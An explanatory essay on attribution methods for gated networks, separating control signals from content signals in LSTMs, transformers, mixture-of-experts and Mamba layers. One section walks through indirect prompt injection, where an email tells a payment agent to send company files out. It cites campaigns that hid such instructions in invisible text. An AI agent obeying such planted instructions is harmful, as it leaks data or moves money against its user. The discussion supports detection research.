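# Control signals and content signals in the attribution of transformer and agent decisions

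## What does it mean for an input to route computation rather than supply content?

Attribution assigns shares of credit for a model's output to the things that helped produce it. In a language model, those can be words of the input, parts inside the model such as single neurons, or whole passages of a long document. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) adds training examples to the list and treats attribution to all of these as one problem of finding a function that gives every candidate cause a score for one output.

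Researchers get such scores in two broad ways. One is intervention, in which they change something, run the model again, and record what happens. Occlusion, an early method for image models, replaces patches of a picture with grey squares and measures how much the prediction changes. The simplest counterpart for text is leave-one-out, which deletes a word or passage and records the change in the output. The other way is backward credit assignment, which starts at the output and passes credit back through the network. Most methods of this kind use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes. Relevance propagation instead distributes the output score backward, layer by layer, using fixed rules.

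Intervention requires at least one extra run for every item tested, while a gradient takes only a few passes through the network, however many items there are. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreto* that a gradient is the limiting case of a perturbation as its size approaches zero. Both methods therefore estimate how the output would change if one item were different, and both have difficulty when the output depends on two items jointly.

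### Two numbers and a product

A gate is a number that multiplies a signal and so sets how much of it passes. Suppose a gate g = 0.5 multiplies a signal s = 4. Half of the signal passes, so the output is p = g × s = 2. Even in this simple case, it is hard to say how much of the 2 to attribute to the gate and how much to the signal.

Setting g to zero lowers p from 2 to 0, and so does setting s to zero. Leave-one-out therefore credits each factor with the full 2, so the credits add up to 4, twice the original value of p. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that changing one feature at a time misses the features' joint effects. The usual fix is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's effect over every subset of the other features. This divides the 2 between g and s, but it does so by treating them alike, and someone has to decide that this is appropriate.

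Removing a gate can mean setting g to 0, which blocks the signal, or taking the gate away, which lets the signal through at full strength, as if g were 1. Under the second reading, p rises from 2 to 4, so the gate was responsible for a loss of 2. The multiplication doesn't favor either reading, and p would be the same if the labels "gate" and "signal" were swapped. Several rules for sharing credit at a gate disagree because each adds an assumption that the function doesn't determine.

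People call g a gate because of its role. A *control signal* is a quantity that determines which information moves on or which computation runs. A *content signal* is the information that moves on or that the computation uses. In a radio, the volume knob provides control and the broadcast provides content. Turning the knob to zero silences the song, and so does the station going off the air, but the knob doesn't determine what the song is. Because the sound depends on both, a single importance score doesn't distinguish their roles.

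### Where the products are in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing but through which layers pass information to one another. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers move information between positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. Both kinds of layer involve a multiplication much like p = g × s.

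An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Write x(t) for the residual stream at position t, where the head will deposit something, and x(i) for the residual stream at a position i from which it may read. The matrices W are learned weights, and d is the length of a key vector. One head then computes:

```
query    q(t) = x(t) W_Q
key      k(i) = x(i) W_K
score    c(t,i) = q(t) · k(i) / √d
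pattern  a(t,i) = exp(c(t,i)) / Σ_j exp(c(t,j))
value    v(i) = x(i) W_V
output   Δx(t) = ( Σ_i a(t,i) v(i) ) W_O
```

The attention score c(t,i) measures how well the query at t matches the key at i. The fourth line is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. Suppose a head can read from two positions with scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the values there are the numbers 4 and 0, the weighted sum is 3. Each weight acts as a gate on a value, but unlike a lone gate, it also depends on the scores at other positions, since a higher score at one position reduces the weights at the others.

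In an attention head, the scores and attention pattern are the control signals, and the value vectors are the content. Elhage and colleagues divide the head in the same way. The query-key (QK) circuit sets the attention pattern, and the output-value (OV) circuit sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to. They call the choice of source tokens "completely separable" from the choice of what to move. To illustrate, they imagine running a model twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and forcing them on the second. In a model with only attention layers, the next-token logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

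Separating where a head reads from what it copies causes observable errors, at least in very small models. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a head can help to complete "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The QK circuit pairs "keep" with "in" or "at", and the OV circuit pairs "keep" with "mind" or "bay". No part of the head handles all three words together, so a head that raises the probability of both correct phrases must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

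It also follows that neither routing nor content explains much alone. According to *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, an online reference note, a head can attend to the right token and write something irrelevant. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite gap, where the content is explained but the routing is not. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off at "Aunt", and continues with "Sally". An earlier explanation, which treated the attention patterns as constants, correctly traced the answer to the word "Sally" earlier in the text. But that is close to useless because it leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word and not to another.

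The MLP has its own gates. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe a design called SwiGLU as the default in modern large language models. Shazeer (2020) proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, with this formula:

```
MLP(x) = ( Swish(x W) ⊗ x V ) W₂,   where Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z)
```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It is easier to see what happens in a single neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) write out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*:

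```
Δx = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out
```

Swish is near zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly equal to its input for large positive ones, so the neuron is mostly off unless x points along w_gate. On the standard reading, the Swish term is the control signal and w_in · x is the content. But both are single numbers, and together they determine how far, and with which sign, the neuron pushes the residual stream along the fixed direction w_out.

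The third case, the mixture-of-experts layer, looks most like routing in the everyday sense. It replaces one MLP with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten top models with disclosed architectures on one well-known leaderboard all used this design. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form of the router, the component that picks the experts:

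```
router logits  r = W_r x + b_r
selection      S = the k experts with the highest logits
gate weights   g_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(r_j),   for i in S
output         h = Σ_{i in S} g_i E_i(x)
```

The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs 8 of them per token. The router logits are control signals because they determine both which experts run and how much weight each one gets. The content is the input x that the experts process and the outputs E_i(x) that they pass on.

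Yoon and colleagues tested how much the choice of experts can matter on its own. They took correct solutions that the model had written to hard mathematics problems and, at each token, replaced the model's choice of eight experts at the final expert layer with 32 alternative sets of eight, keeping the layer's input and all the weights the same. On about 79% of tokens, the swap hardly mattered. The model's own choice gave the next token of the solution a probability of 99.6%, and the best choice they tried gave it 99.8%. On the hardest 7% or so, the figures were 40.2% and 60.6%. Some of that gap comes from picking the best of 33 options after seeing the results. Even so, changing only the control signal can change a prediction substantially, though the effect depends heavily on the token.

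### The same vector can do both jobs

A model uses the same vectors for control and content. In the attention formulas, the residual stream x(i) goes into both the key and the value, so the same vector helps determine whether the head reads from position i and supplies what it reads there. In the expert layer, x goes into the router and then into the chosen experts. Ye and colleagues describe the residual stream as both "state" and "instruction", and they write that dense models, which have no experts, entangle the two. They hope to do better with a router because it responds linearly to x, which lets them separate the part of x that can affect the choice of experts from the part that can't. But the part that affects the choice also goes into the experts as content.

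"Control" and "content" are therefore roles within one operation, so a vector can't be classified as either without specifying the operation. Its role can also change from one operation to the next. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the ways in which an earlier head's output can feed a later head. If it enters through the values, information moves twice and remains content throughout. If it enters through the queries or keys, what the earlier head wrote as content helps determine where the later head attends.

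Control and content can be hard to tell apart within a single operation. Shazeer also tested a "bilinear" MLP, which drops the Swish and multiplies xW by xV. Swapping the two matrices doesn't change what the layer computes, so nothing in the formula marks one factor as the gate. On a task of filling in missing text, where lower scores are better, this layer scored 1.648, slightly better than the 1.663 of the version with a sigmoid gate. SwiGLU scored 1.636 and a plain ungated MLP scored 1.677. The differences are small, and each long training run was done only once, but the results suggest that a model can benefit from the multiplication even when neither factor is identifiable as the gate.

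SwiGLU distinguishes its two factors by giving one of them, the gate, an off state, but the labels "gate" and "input" fit some neurons better than others. Gerstner and Schütze compared the three weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models. In the neurons they call "conditional enrichment", w_out points roughly the same way as w_in, and w_gate is at right angles to both. The labels fit these neurons well because each one detects something in the residual stream and adds more of it if a separate condition holds. About a fifth of all neurons in Llama-3.2-3B are of this kind. In "proportional change" neurons, w_out lies along w_gate instead. For example, suppose a neuron's gate responds to signs that the next word is "review", while w_in measures whether a verb is due. The neuron then makes "review" more or less likely depending on how strongly the model predicts a verb, so the gate supplies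 the content and the input controls what happens to it.

In other neurons, both factors respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. In OLMo-7B they found a neuron that promotes the word "well" when w_gate and w_in both indicate that "well" is coming. Its strongest response in their sample was on the word "Oh". The two weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, but both can still respond to the same concept because two perpendicular vectors can each lie at 45 degrees to a third. I would not call either factor a control signal in such a neuron.

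Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons by their weights alone. By hand, they examined only neurons from the last few layers that looked easy to interpret. Their cases show that the roles can mix, but it is less clear how often they do.

### The invoice in the email

The distinction may be useful outside the study of model internals. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by using outside software. It acts through tool calls, each consisting of a tool name and arguments, such as the name of a payment tool with an account number and an amount.

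Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. The invoice is genuine, but the email also contains an instruction to send the company's files to an outside address. An agent that works properly pays the invoice and ignores the instruction. If it sends the files, it has fallen for an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions planted in text that it retrieves. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent.

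Attackers already try to direct AI agents with instructions hidden in emails and web pages. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails carried fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers, and a hidden instruction for any AI agent that read the message. The senders had set the instruction in white type one pixel high and encoded it in characters that don't show on a screen. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers websites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

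In the run with the genuine invoice, deleting the email removes the payment, because the agent no longer has an account number or an amount. In the run where the agent sends the files, deleting the email removes the file transfer. Leave-one-out therefore gives the email a high score in both runs, so a high score can't be used to flag the second run. As in the earlier p = g × s example, the payment requires both factors, here the user's request and the email.

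For the payment, the user's request determined which tool the agent called and the email supplied the arguments, whereas for the file transfer, the email determined the tool. An attribution method that could distinguish choosing an action from supplying its details might flag the transfer but not the payment.

"Control" means different things for an agent and inside a transformer. For an agent, it means deciding which tool call to make. Inside a transformer, it means attention patterns, gates and router logits. An order injected into an email might work by drawing attention away from the user's request, which would make it a matter of control in both senses. But the order might also travel through the OV circuits of heads that attend to the email anyway, and arrive as ordinary value vectors at the position where the model writes its tool call. The order would then control the agent's decision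 even though it was content in every attention head that carried it.

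## How much credit should a gate get when it multiplies a signal?

Researchers first worked through this question in the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the leading design for text before the transformer. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. At step t, one memory cell computes:

```
memory   c(t) = i(t) × z(t) + f(t) × c(t−1)
output   y(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))
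```

Here z(t) is the new information, tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and i, f and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. The input gate i sets how much of the new information enters the memory, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes to the rest of the network. Each step therefore contains three products of a gate and a signal.

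### Three ways to split a product

Relevance propagation rests on a conservation principle. Each unit passes on all the credit it receives, so the credits of the inputs add up to the output score. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compare this to the conservation of electric charge. For a weighted sum, the principle goes with a natural rule, which is to credit each term in proportion to its size. If 3 is the sum of 2 and 1, the terms get two thirds and one third of the credit. (In practice a little credit gets stuck in bias terms and in a small constant that prevents division by zero.)

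A product has no separate terms to compare when dividing the credit. Conservation requires only that the gate's credit and the signal's credit add up to the product's credit, so it allows any split. The table applies the three main rules for splitting credit to the earlier example, in which g = 0.5, s = 4 and the product has a credit of 2.

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Credit to gate | Credit to signal |
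|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | none | all | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-half | half | half | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-prop | g / (g + s) | s / (g + s) | 0.22 | 1.78 |

The credit LRP-prop assigns depends on the units of the gate and the signal. If the gate were ten times larger and the signal ten times smaller, the product would still be 2, but the gate's credit would rise from 0.22 to 1.85. The rule also behaves badly when the factors have opposite signs. With g = 0.5 and s = −0.4, the product is −0.2, and the rule assigns −1 to the gate and 0.8 to the signal. A variant called LRP-abs uses absolute values to avoid this sign problem.

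### The argument for giving the signal everything

Arras and colleagues give two arguments for LRP-all. The first is that the LSTM's designers added gates to control the flow of information, "but not to be information themselves". The second uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its slopes there. They choose a *root point*, where the function is zero. Each variable's credit is its change from the root point to its actual value, multiplied by the slope at the root point.

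When a gate multiplies a signal, the product is sigmoid(u) × tanh(v), where u is the input to the gate's sigmoid and v is the input to the signal's tanh. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where v = 0. The nearest such point has the same u, so the gate gets no credit. The signal gets sigmoid(u) × v, which differs from the product only because tanh is nonlinear. If the signal doesn't pass through a tanh, its credit equals the product exactly.

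This looks like a proof that gates deserve nothing, but the answer changes if the expansion uses the factors themselves, g and s, as its variables. The product g × s is zero when either factor is zero, so there are more root points to choose from:

- At g = 0.5, s = 0, the signal gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the gate gets nothing, as in LRP-all.
- At g = 0, s = 4, the gate gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the signal gets nothing.
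- At g = 0, s = 0, both slopes are zero. The whole 2 is a joint effect that the first-order terms don't assign to either factor, and splitting it equally gives LRP-half.

The root at g = 0 is nearest to the actual point, since 0.5 is less than 4. The nearest-root criterion, which gave all the credit to the signal before, now gives it all to the gate. Arras and colleagues get their result by measuring distance before the sigmoid, where a fully closed gate is infinitely far away. In those coordinates every root has a zero signal, and the gate's first-order credit is zero at all of them. That choice is defensible, but a gate of 0.0001 suppresses a signal about as well as a gate of 0. The derivation reaches LRP-all from assumptions that already treat the gate and the signal differently.

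### Arithmetic and film reviews

The experimental case for LRP-all on LSTMs is stronger. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on arithmetic, where the correct credits are known. Each item in a sequence has two slots, one of which holds a number. Two of the numbers are in a different slot from the others, and the network has to add those two or subtract the later from the earlier. For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks with a single memory cell each and tested them on 2,500 sequences.

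A good explanation of a subtraction should give the earlier number a credit that rises with its value (a correlation of 1) and the later number a credit that falls with its value (a correlation of −1). The rest of the sequence should get nothing. These are the averages over the 50 networks:

| Method | Correlation, earlier number | Correlation, later number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
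| LRP-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP-half | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP-prop | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

Occlusion, which here sets one item to zero and reruns the network, probably fails because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one relevant number.

The memory formula probably explains why LRP-half fails. The term f(t) × c(t−1) is a product, so at every step the rule assigns half of the old memory's credit to the forget gate. After ten steps, only 1/1024 of the credit is left on the path back to the original number, even if the network forgot nothing. Under LRP-all, credit fades only as fast as the memory does. The addition results fit this explanation, since LRP-half's correlation was 0.51 for the later number and 0.29 for the earlier one.

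None of the inputs in the arithmetic task serves only as control, so an attribution rule can't gain anything by crediting such an input. Earlier versions used separate markers to indicate which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues removed them because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get, and this made the correct attribution unambiguous. LRP-all also did worse when the networks had more memory cells. The researchers suspect that the gates had then begun to store the numbers, which would mean the gates carried information.

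Arras and colleagues also tested a more natural task, using an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences, starting with the words that had the most credit, and measured how much the accuracy fell. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by occlusion scores 100, LRP-all scored 97, LRP-prop 15 and LRP-half −3. They also cite an experiment by Poerner and colleagues on matching verbs to their subjects, in which the two best methods both assigned all the credit to the signal.

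Words that modify other words can still get credit when gates get none. In two-word phrases such as "not good" that the network classed as negative, LRP-all gave the negation an average credit of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. A negation controls its neighbour's meaning in the ordinary sense, but its influence evidently reached the output at least partly through the signals. LRP-all misses only the part of an input's influence that runs through gates.

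### The moneybag

Arras and colleagues also built a case where an input works this way. An agent moves left or right along a line that has coins and a moneybag on it. Coins count toward the reward only if the agent already has the moneybag, and the agent gets the whole reward at the end. An LSTM reads the sequence of events and moves and predicts the reward.

They modified the LSTM for this task. It has no forget gate or output gate, and its two remaining parts read different things:

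```
new information   z(t) = a × sigmoid(W x(t) + b)
input gate        i(t) = sigmoid(U y(t−1) + b′)
memory            c(t) = i(t) × z(t) + c(t−1)
```

The new information, z, depends only on the current input x(t), while the input gate, i, depends only on the memory cells' outputs from the previous step. The trained network stored the moneybag in its memory and used this memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. When a coin arrives, the counter adds i × z, where z reflects the coin and i reflects the moneybag.

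Suppose the agent picks up the moneybag and then three coins, and the network predicts a reward of 3. In an idealised version of the network, LRP-all gives each coin a credit of 1 and the moneybag 0. LRP-half gives each coin 0.5 and sends the other 1.5 back through the gate, toward the memory of the moneybag. LRP-all therefore gives no credit to the event with the largest effect, since leaving out the moneybag would lower the reward from 3 to 0, while leaving out one coin would lower it only to 2.

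The trained network showed the same pattern. LRP-half and LRP-prop detected the moneybag and the moves that led to it, while LRP-all detected only the coins. Arras and colleagues plotted individual episodes but gave no totals over many, and they did not test whether an agent would learn better from the redistributed reward. Their modified LSTM also makes credit assignment easier, because credit that enters its input gate can only go back to information the network retained from earlier steps. In a standard LSTM, the gate also receives the current input, so some of that credit would go to whatever arrived at that step.

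The modified cell also puts the new information through a sigmoid, so neither factor can reach zero and the earlier root-point argument no longer applies. Arras and colleagues say this case needs a different rule. Even so, the example shows that LRP-all can be used to identify which inputs supplied the amount in the counter, but not why those inputs counted.

### Mamba uses both answers

Mamba is a more recent recurrent design, in which the network computes the settings of its memory from the input:

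```
memory         h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)
readout        y(t) = C(t) h(t)
block output   y(t) × Swish(linear function of the input)
```

A(t) works like a forget gate, B(t) sets what enters the memory, and C(t) sets what the network reads out. The block then multiplies the readout by one more gate. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) holds A, B and C fixed, so they get no credit, but applies the half rule to the final gate. This avoids the double counting that ordinary gradients produce at a product.

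They tested each choice by deleting words from film reviews, or patches from images, in order of credit. Their score is the gap between the results of deleting the least important parts first and deleting the most important parts first, so higher is better.

| Treatment | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with the half rule at the block gate | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No credit to the block gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
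| Ordinary gradient at the block gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Ordinary gradient for A, B and C | 0.577 | 0.144 |

At the block gate, giving the signal all the credit did worse than using no special rule. The LSTM result was the opposite, but the two are compatible. The block gate acts once per layer, so the half rule halves the credit once per layer. The memory product recurs at every step, and there MambaLRP holds the gate-like quantity fixed, as LRP-all would, so old information doesn't lose half its credit each time the network reads another word.

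Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the reverse choice, in which the gate gets all the credit and the memory readout gets none, out of the experiment because the readout carries information from far back in the sequence. That is reasonable, but it is again an argument from the part's function. The last row of the table also compares fixed settings with ordinary gradients, not a half rule, so it doesn't show that A, B and C should get exactly zero credit.

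### Gated MLPs in transformers

The same half rule is now in use for the gated MLPs of transformers. For a SwiGLU neuron, write u for w_gate · x and v for w_in · x. The gate, Swish(u), is itself a product, so the neuron multiplies three numbers:

```
p = sigmoid(u) × u × v
```

When a gate u · sigmoid(u) multiplies a signal v, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the sigmoid fixed and splits the credit equally between u and v. With u = 2 and v = 3, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the product is about 5.3, so u and v get about 2.6 each. The gate therefore gets credit for u, which works as an amount, but not for the sigmoid, which works as a switch.

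It makes sense to treat this gate differently from an LSTM's because its value can be negative or greater than 1. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) calls such a gate closed when u is zero or less. But at u = −1, Swish is about −0.27, so a "closed" gate still lets through about a quarter of the signal, with its sign reversed. The root-point argument for LRP-all also doesn't carry over to this gate. Swish is exactly zero at u = 0, so the product has a root where the gate is zero and the signal isn't. In the example with u = 2 and v = 3, that root is the nearest one, and using it gives the signal no credit.

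Since u and v both come from the same vector x, the choice of rule changes which earlier parts of the model get credit, but not the total that reaches x. Suppose one attention head wrote everything in x that w_gate responds to, and another wrote everything that w_in responds to. LRP-half credits the heads equally, while LRP-all gives the first head nothing. If one head wrote both, the two rules agree. The choice should therefore matter most for neurons like Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neurons, where the gate depends on a separate condition, and less where both factors respond to the same concept.

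Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these rules in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that match a verb to its subject. They ranked neurons by credit, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to almost completely reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. In almost all settings, the rules also beat integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, and they needed one backward pass instead of ten.

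This is good evidence for the package of rules, but weaker evidence for the half rule, because the package also holds attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. The most striking result in *RelP* doesn't test the half rule, because it comes from the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, which have no multiplicative gate. For those MLPs, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects of interchange interventions, in which researchers replace an internal value with the one from another input, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found an improvement over gradients in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which do have gated MLPs.

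In an ungated MLP, the selecting part has to get all the credit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes each neuron as an activation that selects a fixed output vector. The vector is a learned weight and doesn't depend on the input, so credit can reach earlier layers only through the activation. If selection counted as pure control and got no credit, attribution would stop at the first MLP. So LSTM gates can't be denied credit on the general principle that they only regulate something else.

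An intervention can measure how much each factor matters for a particular behavior, whereas a fixed rule sets the shares in advance. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines small language models whose MLPs weaken an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. The experiment replaced either the gate or the factor it multiplies with its average over a pair of statements, which removed that factor's differences within the pair and left the rest of the MLP running. In every model with a gated MLP, averaging the non-gate factor restored two to eight times as much of the signal as averaging the gate, so an equal split of credit would have misdescribed the effect.

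The averaging has to happen after the activation function. In the same experiment, freezing the gate before that function reversed the sign of the result. As with the root points, the answer depends on what one counts as part of the gate.

### Letting a second run set the shares

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid a fixed split altogether. They run the model on the original prompt and again on a reference prompt, in which a special end-of-text token replaces the words under study. The text of the response stays the same, and the method explains the change in its log-probability. At a product, each factor gets credit according to how much it changed between the runs:

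```
change in p = (mean of s) × (change in g) + (mean of g) × (change in s)
```

The means are averages over the two runs. Suppose g and s are 0.5 and 4 in the original run and 0.4 and 1 in the reference run. The product falls from 2 to 0.4, a difference of 1.6. The gate gets 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 and the signal gets 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. If the reference run instead had the values at one of the three root points above, the formula would give the same split as before, with all the credit going to the signal, all to the gate, or half to each. The older rules therefore amount to different assumptions about what values the gate and the signal would otherwise have had. DeltaTrace gets those values from an actual run, though someone still has to choose the reference prompt.

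The method also helps with long memories. Liang and colleagues apply it to Gated DeltaNet, a layer that keeps a running memory with one gate for retaining old content and another for writing new content. If the retention gate has the same value in both runs, it gets no credit, and the old content keeps all of its credit. The half rule would halve the old content's credit at every step. If the words under study did change the gate, they get credit for that change, as the moneybag should.

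Such layers make up three quarters of the open model Qwen3.5. The other quarter use ordinary attention with a sigmoid gate on the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a gate of this kind reduces the share of attention that goes to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Attention weights must add up to one, so without a gate, a head with nothing useful to read often puts its weight on the first token. With a gate, the head's output can be reduced instead. Part of the control then lies outside the attention pattern, and a method that looks only at the pattern will miss it.

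Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, another recent method for attributing long responses, on the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Each method could select up to 30% of the text for 48 questions that require combining facts from several passages. DeltaTrace's selection contained every supporting fact for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. DeltaTrace also did better on 9 of 13 tasks in a test that masks the highest-ranked words and measures how quickly the response's probability falls. That test may favor DeltaTrace because it masks words with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run. The comparison of supporting facts avoids this problem because it relies on annotations. Neither test shows how much the rule for gates contributed, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

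## Should attribution hold the attention pattern fixed or trace through it?

An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so an attribution method has to decide whether to give the weight credit, as with any other gate. But the weight is also computed from other words. The method has to pass any credit it gives the weight back through the softmax to the query and the keys, which get none if the weight gets none.

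The two-position head from earlier has scores of 1.1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3. In this example, the backward pass assigns that output a credit of 3.

### Two rules for one head

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, hold the attention pattern fixed. Their method, now known as CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the weights as constants, which turns the head into an ordinary weighted sum. Each value gets credit in proportion to what it adds. Write R for credit and o(t) for the weighted sum of values at position t. For each entry of the vectors:

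```
R(v(i))   = Σ_t [ a(t,i) v(i) / o(t) ] × R(o(t))
R(a(t,i)) = 0
```

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, trace through the pattern. They apply the half rule to the product and then add a rule for the softmax:

```
R(v(i))   = ½ × the credit under CP-LRP
R(a(t,i)) = ½ × Σ over entries of [ a(t,i) v(i) / o(t) ] × R(o(t))
R(c(t,i)) = c(t,i) × ( R(a(t,i)) − a(t,i) × Σ_j R(a(t,j)) )
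```

A score is itself a product of a query and a key, so each of them gets half of the score's credit. In the example, the credit of 3 ends up here:

| Destination | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the first position | 3 | 1.5 |
| Key at the first position | 0 | 0.21 |
| Query | 0 | 0.21 |
| Lost at the softmax | 0 | 1.09 |

Because the softmax rule multiplies by the score itself, adding 1 to both scores would change their credits from 0.41 and 0 to 0.79 and −0.38. The attention pattern and the output would stay the same, since a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The credits would still sum to 0.41, so the total credit that passes through a softmax means more than the credit of any single score.

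ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduced, also holds the pattern fixed, but it works forward. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the logit of a predicted word is a sum of contributions from the layers. With the attention weights as constants, an attention layer's contribution divides further into one part for each position it read from:

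```
contribution of position j = [ Σ_heads a(t,j) v(j) W_O ] · U_w
```

U_w is the vector that turns the final residual stream into the logit of word w. By the middle layers, each position holds a mixture of several words, and ALTI-Logit estimates the proportions. In one illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The method gives each MLP a single total contribution and doesn't trace it back to any word.

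### The change in the code

Switching between CP-LRP and AttnLRP takes very little code. Deep-learning libraries have a detach function that keeps a quantity's value but stops gradients from flowing back through it:

```
CP-LRP     out = detach(a) · v
AttnLRP    out = 0.5 · (a · v) + detach( 0.5 · (a · v) )
```

Both lines produce the same output as the original head. The credit of any quantity is then its value times its gradient. Ali and colleagues proposed the CP-LRP line. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, worked out the AttnLRP line, which also handles the product of queries and keys. They proved that the softmax needs no change, because Achtibat and colleagues' rule for it is the same as multiplying each score by its gradient. On two models, this version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.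 ALTI-Logit needs a specially written second forward pass instead of gradients.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP disagree only about attention. In normalization layers, which divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, both hold the divisor fixed. Ali and colleagues showed that with ordinary gradients, almost all the credit disappears in these layers.

### The reasons behind the two rules

Ali and colleagues argue for holding the pattern fixed because it conserves credit. In plain gradient × input, where each input's credit is its value times its slope, an attention head creates or destroys credit. They show that, for centered inputs, the error is proportional to the covariance between the scores and the content. These usually vary together because both come from the same vectors. In the example, the larger value also has the higher score, and the covariance is 0.825. The value gets a credit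 of 3, and the key and the query get 0.825 each, for a total of 4.65 from an output of 3. Holding the pattern fixed removes the excess 1.65. Otherwise, heads of this kind would take up too much of the explanation, and heads with a negative covariance too little.

As with other gates, conservation alone doesn't determine whether attribution should hold the attention pattern fixed, since the half rule satisfies it too. Ali and colleagues also rely on the success of LRP-all in LSTMs.

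Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP makes it impossible to explain anything in terms of queries and keys. They accept a loss of credit at the softmax because the scores aren't responsible for the whole pattern. Even if all N scores are zero, each position still gets a weight of 1/N. On this view, it is plausible that the rule leaves 1.09 of the pattern's 1.5 unassigned in the example, since equal weights would already produce 2 of the output's 3.

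Earlier versions of relevance propagation forced the softmax to conserve credit, and they were unstable. Achtibat and colleagues gave Llama 2 an article about Mount Everest and asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. Two rules that conserve credit produced values as large as 10¹⁵, while values from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave the most credit to the correct number in the article. CP-LRP gave much of its credit to the start-of-text token and some irrelevant words.

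### Deletion tests favor tracing

Achtibat and colleagues also ran tests on many texts. For Llama 2, they used the same kind of deletion score as in the Mamba experiments. For Flan-T5 and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, they counted how often the token with the most credit lay inside the correct answer to a question. AttnLRP scored best on all four tasks.

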